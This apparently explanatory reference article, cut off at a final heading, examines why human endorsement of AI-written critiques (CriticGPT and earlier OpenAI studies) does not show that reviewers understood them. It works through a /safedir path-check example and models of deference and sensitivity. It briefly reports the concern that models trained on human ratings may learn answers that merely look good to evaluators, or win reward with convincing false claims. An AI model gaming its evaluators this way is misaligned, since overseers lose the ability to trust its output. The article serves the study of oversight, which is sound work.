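# Why agreeing with an AI's critique does not show that the reviewer understood it

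## What it means to agree with a critique and what it means to understand it

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, usually by another AI model, and writes critiques of it. Each critique is a claim that the work has a particular flaw, usually with a reason. A person, called the evaluator, then reads the critique and decides whether it is right.

Critics exist because of the way developers train and check AI systems. They train assistants such as ChatGPT through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. The method is therefore limited by the raters' judgement. OpenAI reported in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for raters to spot. When raters miss a mistake,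 they reward the answer that contains it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that a model might then learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically wrong.

Reviewers also have too much to read. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), programmers paid to review ChatGPT's code took a median of about fifty minutes per answer, while ChatGPT produces such an answer in seconds.

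Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided, and a critic is one of the simplest. Using a critic assumes, as Saunders and colleagues spell out, that checking a critique is easier than reviewing the work from scratch, just as verifying a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. That is plausible, and it is true for a great many bugs. But a critic helps evaluators judge the work only if they check its critique, because agreeing without checking just approves the critic's judgment.

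Evaluators record little about how they judged a critique. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, which dealt mostly with summaries of texts, the record could be a yes or a no to whether a critique was valid and helpful. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the label was "Yes". The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so anyone who knows the game can see at once why the critique is right. An evaluator who doesn't know the game could still answer "Yes" without seeing why.

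McAleese and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on several qualities of a critique, including whether it caught a particular bug and whether it contained invented ones. They also gave some reviewers a form already filled in with the critic's comments and counted how many the reviewers kept, edited or removed. In ordinary software work, the record of agreement may be a change to the code. A tick, a high rating, a comment left in place and a rewritten line are all endorsements, meaning recorded acts of agreeing with a critique.

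### The "/safedir" example

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic, CriticGPT, with a short piece of Python. The task was to write a function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Real systems depend on rules like this one: a service that lets strangers name a file has to keep them away from everything else on the disk. ChatGPT's function first uses abspath() to put both the requested path and the safe directory into absolute form, written out in full from the root of the disk. Then it applies a single test:

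`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

The function raises an error when the path does not start with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that startswith() is insecure here and that users could get around the check "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". It recommended using commonpath() instead, "or a more robust method of path containment".

The problem with similar names is the easier half of the critique to understand. The startswith() test compares characters without checking where a directory's name ends. The path "/safedir_old/x" is in "/safedir_old", a sibling of "/safedir", but its first eight characters are "/safedir", so it passes the test and the function returns the file.

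Putting the paths into absolute form does not help with this, but it does block the best-known attack on code of this kind, which is to ask for something like "/safedir/../etc/passwd". According to the Python documentation's *os.path* page, abspath() collapses extra slashes and ".." steps, which mean "go up one directory". It therefore turns that path into "/etc/passwd", which does not start with "/safedir".

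The most obvious repair is to end the safe directory with a slash, as in "/safedir/", so that "/safedir_old" no longer matches. This works only if the programmer adds the slash after calling abspath(), because abspath() removes a closing slash.

commonpath() does close the hole, because it compares whole directory names. The longest path that "/safedir_old/x" and "/safedir" have in common is "/", the root, and the programmer can refuse any request for which the result is not "/safedir". That last comparison is essential. On a Unix-like system any two absolute paths share at least the root, so a programmer who merely pastes the recommended call into the test in place of startswith() gets a check that refuses nothing.

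The remaining problem is symbolic links (symlinks), which are directory entries that point to a file or directory somewhere else. Suppose "/safedir/link" points to "/etc/passwd", the system's list of user accounts. The path passes both tests because it starts with "/safedir", and the longest path it shares with "/safedir" is "/safedir". The tests miss the link because abspath() and commonpath() work on the text of a path and do not follow links. According to the Python documentation, realpath() replaces a link with its target. To stop both attacks, a programmer has to run realpath() on both paths before comparing them with commonpath().

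| Path requested | Where the file really is | abspath(), then startswith() | abspath(), then commonpath() | realpath(), then commonpath() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/x | inside | allows | allows | allows |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | outside | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir_old/x | outside | **allows** | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir/link (points to /etc/passwd) | outside | **allows** | **allows** | refuses |

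So CriticGPT was right about both dangers, and the one function it recommended by name deals with only one of them.

Two evaluators could both mark the AI's comment "valid" for different reasons, and the data would record their answers identically. The first might work through everything above, notice that the remedy is incomplete, and decide that the objection still stands. The second might only half remember the function and agree because the security warning sounds right.

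Careful and experienced people can also end up in the second position. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like “os.path.commonprefix()”*, traced the same character-by-character comparison through decades of Python code. Pip, the standard installer for Python packages, contained it from 2019 until an advisory in February 2026. In 2022 the security company Trellix ran a campaign to repair unsafe file extraction in public projects, and its repair, proposed in more than 61,000 code changes, contained the same faulty comparison, apparently copied from pip. The people involved knew that paths must stay inside a directory and were trying to enforce that rule, but they still missed the flaw in the check.

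Security databases also list the two faults as separate vulnerabilities. In 2025, both were present in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to files and tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers the matching prefix, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), from an open vulnerability database, covers the symbolic links. An evaluator can easily understand one fault and miss the other, so understanding of a critique comes in degrees even when the form offers only "valid" and "invalid".

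### Understanding as something a person can do

Philosophers have studied the difference between the two evaluators under the name "understanding why". Alison Hills's account in "Understanding Why" (2016) fits critiques best because it ties understanding to abilities, which one can look for. In Hills's moral example, a person believes that giving to charity is right because people in great need have a claim on our help, but believes this purely on somebody's word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarises the case, such a person may have only a very dim sense of how the two claims are related. They lack "cognitive control", the ability to work with the relation between a reason and what it is a reason for. Someone with cognitive control can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, and the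 reason from the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones.

Comprehending a critique in this sense means grasping what the flaw is and why it is a flaw, and the first evaluator can show this in several ways. She can restate the reason in her own words, for example by saying that the test compares letters and a sibling directory's name can begin with the same letters. She can locate both flaws, the sibling problem in the comparison and the symlink problem in the conversion above it. She can also work out consequences, for example that "/safedir2/notes.txt" gets through and "/home/safedir/x" does not.

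She can also handle a changed case, which is where the second evaluator is most likely to fail. The faulty check in pip called a function named commonprefix() on the two paths and tested whether the result equalled the directory, which is equivalent to using startswith(). An evaluator who has learnt only that startswith() is bad will approve that code. He may also object to a version that keeps startswith() and adds the slash in the right place, even though it correctly rejects paths in sibling directories.

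Some philosophers deny that these abilities make understanding special. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that they are the same cognitive abilities found in ordinary knowledge, and not a kind of practical know-how. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial". But Sullivan accepts that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why, and disputes only what sort of ability they are. On either view, an evaluator who can do none of these things with a critique does not understand it.

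A second dispute is over whether one party can give another understanding just by telling them something. It bears more directly on critics, because a critique is a kind of telling. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does, and Hills agrees, because abilities in general are hard to pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Stephen Grimm, in which I ask why you are late, you say "traffic", and I understand perfectly. The usual reply is that the hearer needs the right concepts beforehand. That seems correct, and it fits the "/safedir" case. A programmer who has met the sibling-directory bug before needs only the words "startswith() is insecure" to understand the whole problem, while a reader without that background gets only a true sentence. Whether a critique has conveyed understanding therefore depends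 a good deal on the reader's background, which a tick does not record.

To understand why something is so, a person must also be right that it is so and right about the reason. Most philosophers take this for granted, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, which gives an example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone who blames an arsonist for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. A third evaluator might make the same kind of mistake by reading CriticGPT's comment, thinking of the familiar ".." attack and ticking "valid". She is right that the code is insecure and can explain her reason fluently, but the reason is wrong, because abspath() stops that attack. She has what Wayne Riggs calls "intelligibility", which means that the pieces fit together for her, whether or not they match the facts.

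### True, endorsed, believed, understood

A single tick can be taken to mean that the critique is true, that the evaluator endorses it, that the evaluator believes it, or that the evaluator understands it. These often occur together, so it is easy to infer one from another. The "/safedir" comment shows how each can hold without the next.

An evaluator can reject a correct critique. For example, he might try the function on "/etc/passwd" and "/safedir/../etc/passwd", see it refuse both, and mark the critique "invalid". He did more work than many evaluators would, but he happened to pick two attacks that the code blocks.

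People can endorse a critique without believing it. Another evaluator doubts that the weakness is real on her company's server, where she thinks nobody can create a sibling directory or a link. She ticks "valid" anyway, because she can rewrite the line in a minute, while arguing about it would take ten. She accepts the critique in the philosophers' sense of treating it as true for some purpose, without believing it.

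An evaluator who ticked "valid" because the warning sounded right believes the critique without understanding it. He is sincerely confident that the code is insecure, and he is right. But if he saw pip's version the next day, he would approve it.

Evaluators can also agree with a false critique, or understand a critique thoroughly and not endorse it. If CriticGPT had objected that "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets through, the critique would have been false, but many evaluators would have marked it "valid" because it looked so much like a textbook warning. An evaluator who sees both faults, and sees that commonpath() doesn't address the symlinks, might mark the comment "invalid" because it recommends only half a repair. Her mark would then be the same as that of the man who tried two paths and found nothing wrong.

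## What an agreement rate can show: the arithmetic

An endorsement rate depends on how often the critic is right, how often evaluators understand its critiques, and what they do with the ones they don't understand. The small model below, which is this reference's own illustration and not a result from any study, shows why we can't infer understanding from the rate alone.

Suppose a share v of a critic's critiques is valid and the rest are false. An evaluator understands a share u of the critiques and judges those correctly, endorsing the valid ones and rejecting the false ones. She endorses the others at a fixed rate δ, the deference rate, whether they are valid or not. Her endorsement rate E is then

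E = u·v + (1 − u)·δ

Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time (v = 0.9), and an evaluator who has noticed this marks 90% of the critiques she can't follow as "valid" (δ = 0.9). If she understands 80% of the critiques, E = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9. E is also 0.9 if she understands none of them.

With complete deference (δ = 1), the agreement rate falls as understanding rises. E is 1.00 when u is 0 and 0.92 when u is 0.8, because an evaluator who understands most of the critiques rejects some of the false ones. A manager who ranked evaluators by their agreement with the critic would rank the one who understood nothing highest.

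That evaluator may even be acting sensibly. If 90% of critiques are good, someone who cannot tell good ones from bad and wants to be right as often as possible should endorse them all. He will then be right 90% of the time, compared with 82% if he endorses nine in ten at random. People have other reasons to defer, but this one alone moves δ towards 1 when the critic is good.

*MuseCritic* (2026), a paper on an AI model that writes critiques of songs, reports a bare agreement rate. Three reviewers judged each of 100 critiques. All three accepted 82 of them, two accepted 14, and only one accepted the other 4, so 96% passed by majority vote. In total, the reviewers accepted 278 out of 300 times, or 93%. If three people each accepted 93% of critiques at random, without listening to the songs, they would on average produce about 80 unanimous passes, 19 passes by two votes and 1 failure. The real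 split has a few more failures, which suggests that the reviewers were reacting to something in the critiques, and they may well have listened with great care. But the pass rate would be about the same if they hadn't. The paper's confidence interval of 90% to 98% doesn't settle this, because it accounts only for chance in which 100 songs were picked.

### What one endorsement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. Here the hypothesis is that the evaluator understood a particular critique.

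If nobody knows whether the critique is valid, an evaluator who understands it endorses it with probability v, and one who doesn't endorses it with probability δ, so the ratio of the two probabilities is v/δ. If the researcher knows that the critique is valid, an evaluator who understands it always endorses it, and the ratio is 1/δ. If the researcher plants a false critique, an evaluator who understands it always rejects it, and one who doesn't rejects it with probability 1 − δ, so the ratio for a rejection is 1/(1 − δ).

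| What the evaluator does (v = 0.9) | Likelihood ratio | If δ = 0.9 | If δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a critique of unknown validity | v/δ | 1.0 | 9 |
| Endorses a critique known to be valid | 1/δ | 1.11 | 10 |
| Rejects a planted false critique | 1/(1 − δ) | 10 | 1.11 |

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before she gives her verdict, that a deferential evaluator (δ = 0.9) understands a critique. That chance rises to 53% if she endorses a valid critique and to 91% if she rejects a false one. Now suppose she judges a series of critiques of the same kind, and either understands all of them or understands none and endorses each at random with probability 0.9. It then takes about 22 endorsements of valid critiques to give as much evidence of understanding as one rejection of a false critique.

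The last column describes an evaluator who rejects nearly everything she can't confirm. Her endorsements are strong evidence that she understood the critique, but her rejections are almost no evidence of it. Rejections without understanding do occur. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined cases where a weak AI judge had correctly rejected a wrong answer. They marked 30–75% of these rejections as "lucky" because the judge had not done the work to justify them. So a researcher who plants false critiques also needs to include valid ones, to check whether the evaluator is just rejecting everything.

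### Estimating understanding from planted critiques

Let H be the rate at which evaluators endorse valid critiques, and F the rate at which they endorse planted false ones. In the model,

H = u + (1 − u)·δ

F = (1 − u)·δ

Evaluators can endorse a valid critique through understanding or deference, but they endorse a false one only through deference. Subtracting F from H therefore leaves u, and δ is F/(1 − u). If evaluators endorse 96% of valid critiques (H) and 36% of planted false ones (F), then u is 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.6, and δ is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. Memory researchers use the same algebra. *'Forget me (not)?'*, for instance, uses it to separate real recognition of an item from a general readiness to say "yes, I've seen that".

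Out of 1,000 critiques from a critic that is right 90% of the time, the evaluator endorses 864 of the 900 valid ones and 36 of the 100 false ones, so she rejects 36 valid critiques and 64 false ones. Her judgment raises the share of valid critiques from 90% in the full set to 96% among those she endorses. Yet her overall endorsement rate is 90%, the same as that of the evaluator who understood nothing.

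People who review an AI's answers do not always do better than they would by accepting all of them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could question an early OpenAI model that answered exactly three of the four correctly. They got 71% of the questions right, but would have got 75% right by copying the model's answers. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so they agreed with 62.5% of its wrong answers. The overall score implies that they agreed with about 82% of its right ones.

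Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested what happens when people see more of an AI system's workings. They showed 240 people used-car listings with an AI verdict, right 75% of the time, on whether each price was reasonable. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical details, each with a written explanation. Agreement with the AI was 65% in the first group and 74% in the second, but it was higher by almost the same amount for right and wrong verdicts. Participants' accuracy was also higher in the second group, 66.9% against 61.8%, because the AI was usually right. Agreeing with it every time would have given an accuracy of 75%.

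*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) collected data from ten earlier datasets. People in these data were far less willing to follow the AI. When the AI contradicted them, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong.

| Experiment | Follow right advice (H) | Follow wrong advice (F) | H − F | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, verdict only | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
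| Mishra and colleagues, all verdicts and explanations | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Recchia and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Berger and colleagues, advice contradicts own view | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The last two columns come from putting these results into the model. The participants were judging advice, not critiques, so H − F stands for any ability to tell right advice from wrong, including prior knowledge. Even so, this ability is small in every row, while the deference rate ranges from 0.23 to 0.78. An experimenter who recorded only how often people agreed would mostly be measuring deference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly points out that users who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well but are merely complying.

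### When valid critiques just sound better

The subtraction works only if evaluators who don't understand a critique are equally likely to endorse it whether it is valid or false. They might not be, because a critic that has found a real bug may name the line and sound definite, while a false critique may be vaguer. Suppose evaluators understand none of the critiques and judge entirely by style, endorsing 95% of the valid ones and 60% of the false ones. H − F is then 0.35, and a researcher who relied on the subtraction would report that the evaluators understood 35% of the critiques.

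Their endorsements would be useful at first. With v at 0.9, about 93% of the critiques they endorsed would be valid. But this improvement would disappear once the critic wrote its false critiques in the same definite tone.

With separate deference rates for valid and false critiques, δ₁ and δ₂, the difference becomes

H − F = u + (1 − u)·(δ₁ − δ₂)

Now there are three unknowns and only two measurements. The figures of 0.96 and 0.36 fit an evaluator who understands 60% of the critiques just as well as one who understands none but can tell the real ones from the planted ones by their style. If the planted critiques sound better than the real ones, H − F is instead too low.

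F still sets an upper limit on understanding. If understanding a false critique means rejecting it, an evaluator who endorses 36% of planted false critiques cannot have understood more than 64% of them, however much style influenced the endorsements. To find out how much of that 64% is understanding, we have to look at how people reached their answers. Recchia and colleagues did this for the 72 cases in which participants were right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself or worked towards the answer by probing it in different ways. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time, and in 4 the participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

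### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory describes the same two quantities more generally. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart, and response bias is how much the person leans towards one answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

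In its standard form, every critique gives the evaluator some impression of how valid it is. The impressions from valid and false critiques form two overlapping bell curves, and the evaluator endorses any critique whose impression is above a cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves. With z(H) as the point on a standard bell curve that has a share H of the curve below it,

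d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

Rates of 0.96 and 0.36 give a d′ of 2.11 and a c of −0.70. A negative c means a leaning towards endorsement, but some studies count a rejection as the positive answer, and there it means a leaning towards rejection.

A single accuracy score doesn't show which of the two has changed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and they varied how detailed this account was. The reviewers caught nearly every error at every level of detail. But as the accounts got longer, the most susceptible reviewer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. It had become more inclined to reject recommendations without getting better at finding errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026)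 warns that the usual measures of performance and agreement miss such shifts in human users too.

It also matters whether the bell curves or the simpler model is closer to the truth. H − F assumes that people either detect the answer or guess, with nothing in between. Suppose instead an evaluator has the bell-curve sensitivity of 2.11 and changes only her criterion. If she endorses only 10% of false critiques, H − F is 0.70. At 36% it is 0.60, and at 60% it is 0.39. Her apparent understanding almost halves even though her ability to tell valid from false critiques hasn't changed.

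In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had equal sensitivity and differed only in bias. Both H − F and d′ often showed differences in sensitivity that did not exist. In earlier simulations they describe, the rate of false findings rose with sample size, to as high as 100%. They recommend da, which uses confidence ratings and lets the two bell curves have different widths.

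The all-or-nothing u is a simplification, because understanding comes in degrees. Publishing H and F themselves is safest, since readers can then apply either model. Small tests also need a correction, because z is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual one, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. An evaluator who endorses none of five planted critiques then has an F of 0.5/6, or about 0.08.

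Changing the measure doesn't remove the influence of style, however. The evaluators who endorsed 95% of valid critiques and 60% of false ones have a d′ of 1.39, even though they understood none of the critiques.

### Agreement between evaluators who share a critic

Researchers who don't know the right answers often check evaluators against each other. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two evaluators who each endorse a random 90% of critiques will agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by what that difference would be if the evaluators agreed perfectly. The two evaluators who endorse at random get a kappa of about 0.

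Kappa does not correct for copying. Suppose a critic calls 30 programs flawed and 70 sound, and two evaluators copy its verdicts. The evaluators agree on all 100 programs. Chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so kappa is (1 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 1, a perfect score, even if every one of the critic's verdicts is wrong.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved the general point in *Experts* (2001), which asks how laypeople should choose between rival authorities. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, then once you know what he thinks, a follower's agreement gives you no further evidence that the guru is right. Agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A follower who agrees only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower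 a "non-discriminating reflector".

If an evaluator has u = 0 and a single deference rate, H and F are equal, so an endorsement doesn't change the odds that the critique is valid. For the evaluator with rates of 0.96 and 0.36, an endorsement multiplies those odds by 0.96/0.36, or 2.67. Odds of 9 to 1 become 24 to 1, which is the 96% probability found earlier.

If a second evaluator with the same rates judges independently and also endorses the critique, the odds rise to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If he copies her, they stay at 24 to 1, or 96%. If the two work separately but understand exactly the same critiques, the probability reaches only 96.3%, so keeping evaluators apart is not enough when they have the same gaps in knowledge.

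An evaluator can read the critic's reasons and still judge independently. Goldman allows that someone can hear another person's argument, look for objections that person never considered, and agree only after answering them. Evaluators can do this if they understand the critique, but not if they merely find it convincing.

Experiments show how much agreement a shared AI source can create. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations. Full agreement among five annotators was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the interface highlighted an AI model's suggested labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement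 with an AI rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions.

Berger and colleagues had a person and an AI each decide alone, then had a second person settle any disagreement. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who had never seen the AI's answers still tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, much like the two evaluators with the same gaps.

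### When an endorsement rate is informative

Rearranging the first formula gives the share of critiques that an evaluator understands:

u = (E − δ)/(v − δ)

To use the formula, a researcher has to know v and δ, and the two have to be far apart. Suppose v is 0.9 and δ is only 0.2 because the evaluator endorses little that she hasn't confirmed herself. An endorsement rate of 0.62 then means she understands 60% of the critiques, and an error of 0.02 in the rate changes that estimate by only about 3 percentage points. If δ is 0.8, an evaluator who understands the same 60% has an endorsement rate of 0.86, and the same error changes the estimate by 20 points. If δ is 0.9, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

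A wrong guess about v causes a similar error. If 90% of the critiques were valid and the evaluator understood 60% of them, a researcher who believed that only 85% were valid would conclude, with δ at 0.8, that the evaluator understood 120% of the critiques. With δ at 0.2, the same mistake would give 65%.

A high endorsement rate is therefore good evidence of understanding when evaluators seldom endorse what they can't follow and the researcher knows how many critiques are valid. With δ at 0.2, an evaluator who understood none of the critiques would endorse 20% of them, and one who understood them all would endorse 90%. Two evaluators who understood none would both endorse a given critique 4% of the time if they worked independently, and 20% of the time if one copied the other.

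## How critique experiments counted endorsed critiques as flaws found

The practice of giving evaluators AI-written critiques goes back largely to two OpenAI experiments, one on summaries by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and one on code by McAleese and colleagues in 2024. Both teams wanted to know whether an AI critic helps people find flaws, and in some of their main results they counted a flaw as found when somebody agreed with a critique. Both teams knew this was a weak measure and added checks. The checks are good evidence that the critics found real flaws, but they test the critics more than the people who read the critiques.

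### Fifty percent more critiques

Saunders and colleagues gave each evaluator a text of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about it, and a short summary that answered the question. The evaluator had to list as many different critiques of the summary as she could, reading only as much of the text as she needed. Some evaluators worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques by an AI model, ordered by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and could see the estimates. They could click a "use" button to copy a critique into their list, then edit it or leave it unchanged.

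Evaluators who could use the critic listed about 50% more critiques than unaided evaluators did. They took most of the critiques on their lists from the critic, and edited only 15.3% of the ones they took. The number they took was about equal to the total that unaided evaluators wrote, so they must have written only about half as many of their own as unaided evaluators did.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the public announcement of the work, reports that the assisted group "finds 50% more flaws than the control group". But the experimenters counted critiques on a list, and a person can add a critique without checking it.

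The count also rose with the number of critiques shown. In an earlier trial, evaluators listed an average of 0.74 critiques per summary with no help, 1.06 when they saw four AI critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. The longer list may have covered more real flaws, or people who have to list everything they can think of may click on more critiques when more are shown. The same doubt applies to the evaluators' ratings of the AI's summaries, which averaged 5.6 out of 7 without the critic and 4.9 with it.

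Some critiques are so simple that a tick does show understanding. In one sample from a separate test of the critic, a summary had "principals" where it needed "principles", and all five AI critiques were about that word. A human evaluator accepted the three that gave the right spelling and rejected the two that said to add an "l" or an "a". The two wrong corrections worked like planted false critiques, and the evaluator could hardly have sorted the five without understanding the mistake. But OpenAI conceded that judging summaries is not difficult for people, and a tick is much harder to interpret when the task is more difficult.

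### Checking for the intended flaw

Saunders and colleagues recognized that evaluators who see many critiques may accept some that are wrong, and that a misleading critique of a good summary looks the same in the data as a good critique of a bad one.

Their remedy used summaries that contractors had written to mislead. Each contained a severe flaw that was hard to spot, and its writer had recorded the intended critique. The writers then read the critiques that other evaluators had listed for their summaries, checked whether any covered the intended flaw, and judged whether the others were valid.

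| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Much of the original claim still holds, because the intended flaws were real and evaluators with the critic listed them more often. The difference of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

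The share of valid critiques barely changed, but evaluators with the critic listed more invalid critiques as well as more valid ones. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives the total number of critiques per summary, which rose from about 0.85 to about 1.35. Of the extra 0.5, about 0.34 were valid and 0.16, roughly a third, were not.

The check also doesn't show whether the evaluators understood the flaws they listed. If the intended flaw was among the AI's critiques, an evaluator who clicked "use" got credit for finding it, whether or not she had gone back to the text.

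Evaluators took roughly one critique per summary out of as many as eight, but this does not show that they chose carefully. An evaluator who always clicked on the top critique and moved on would also have taken one per summary. The AI had learned to estimate helpfulness from the yes-or-no judgements of the same pool of contractors, so the top critique was usually one that contractors from that pool would accept. The AI may therefore have done part of the selecting. To find out, the experimenters would have needed to know how many of the unused critiques were also valid.

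The researchers had a better way to test whether evaluators understood a critique. While collecting some of their training data, they had people highlight the text that a critique rested on. An evaluator who can do that has at least located the evidence. For the experiment with the critic, however, the researchers report asking only how severe each flaw was and what category it belonged to.

They also found that when two people ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked the summaries. This casts doubt on the idea that critiques are easier to judge than the work itself.

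### Planting bugs and describing them

McAleese and colleagues built their method around reference flaws. Programmers took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other programmers could then rate critiques of the altered code on whether they mentioned that bug.

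The team planted bugs to avoid several problems with relying on endorsement alone. Style influences which critiques people prefer. People may struggle to check a critique's obscure claims, and they may not notice what it leaves out. Many answers also contain no serious flaw.

One of the paper's samples shows how obscure a claim can be. CriticGPT reviewed a short Python program for encrypting messages and made two substantive comments, which sound equally expert. One was that the program loads its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. The other was that the program throws away the authentication tag, a code that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The comment about the tag is right, because the program discards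 the tag when it encrypts and never checks one when it decrypts. That leaves the comment about the library's name, and to judge it a reviewer has to know how two similar Python packages are installed.

Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of the planted bug. They agreed more about whether a critique included the bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of faulty ChatGPT code was better when they had no reference bug.

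Because the raters had a description of each planted bug, they could check whether a critique had caught it without having to be persuaded by the critique. That makes this a good test of a critic, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid programmers did. But the raters only had to see that the critique and the description referred to the same bug, which is possible without understanding why it is a bug.

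The team also trained CriticGPT on such ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. After planting a bug, each programmer ranked three AI critiques alongside their own description of the bug. A second model learned to predict the rankings of overall quality and scored CriticGPT's critiques during training. The raters knew the truth about the planted bug but had to judge everything else in a critique for themselves, so training could reward a false claim if it convinced them. The team still had good reason to use planted bugs, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in its automated tests, probably because the ratings were less consistent.

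### Comments already on the form

McAleese and colleagues gave programmers forms pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. The programmers often kept comments unchanged or removed them, and less often reworded comments or added their own.

A kept comment is even weaker evidence than a click on "use", because comments on a pre-filled form stay unless the reviewer removes them. The removals are informative because each one takes a decision. Programmers working with CriticGPT produced reviews about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone, but with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. Deleting comments at random would not have produced this result. When the researchers made CriticGPT write shorter critiques, it invented fewer bugs but also missed more real problems. The programmers did better than that trade-off, so they must have removed bad comments more often than good ones.

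This is the best evidence in the paper that reviewers understood some of what they read, although they may also have relied on style if the invented bugs were described more vaguely. Their reviews still contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than reviews by programmers who worked alone.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, show how much a pre-filled form can change a score. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from a blank form and a third from a review by GPT-4. The rest started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted issue but presented as automatically generated.

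| Starting point | Planted issues already on the form | Planted issues in the final review |
|---|---|---|
| Blank form | none | 50% (median) |
| GPT-4's review | 42% (average) | 50% (median) |
| Complete review | 100% | usually 100% |

The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, but that figure overstates how much it helped them. Their final reviews contained no more of the planted issues than reviews written from scratch, because they added very little to what GPT-4 had already found. They mostly looked at the lines it had commented on. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. The reviews contained more issues overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

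Developers given the complete review scored almost perfectly. They may well have checked every comment, but a developer who submitted the form unread would have scored 100%. The planted issues included no false comment to catch someone who kept them all. The complete review didn't make developers significantly more confident. Tufano and colleagues suggest this is because a review points to places in the code without helping anyone understand the code. They also warn that, with only 24 reviews per group, the study may have been too small to detect some effects.

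### The "flawless" answers

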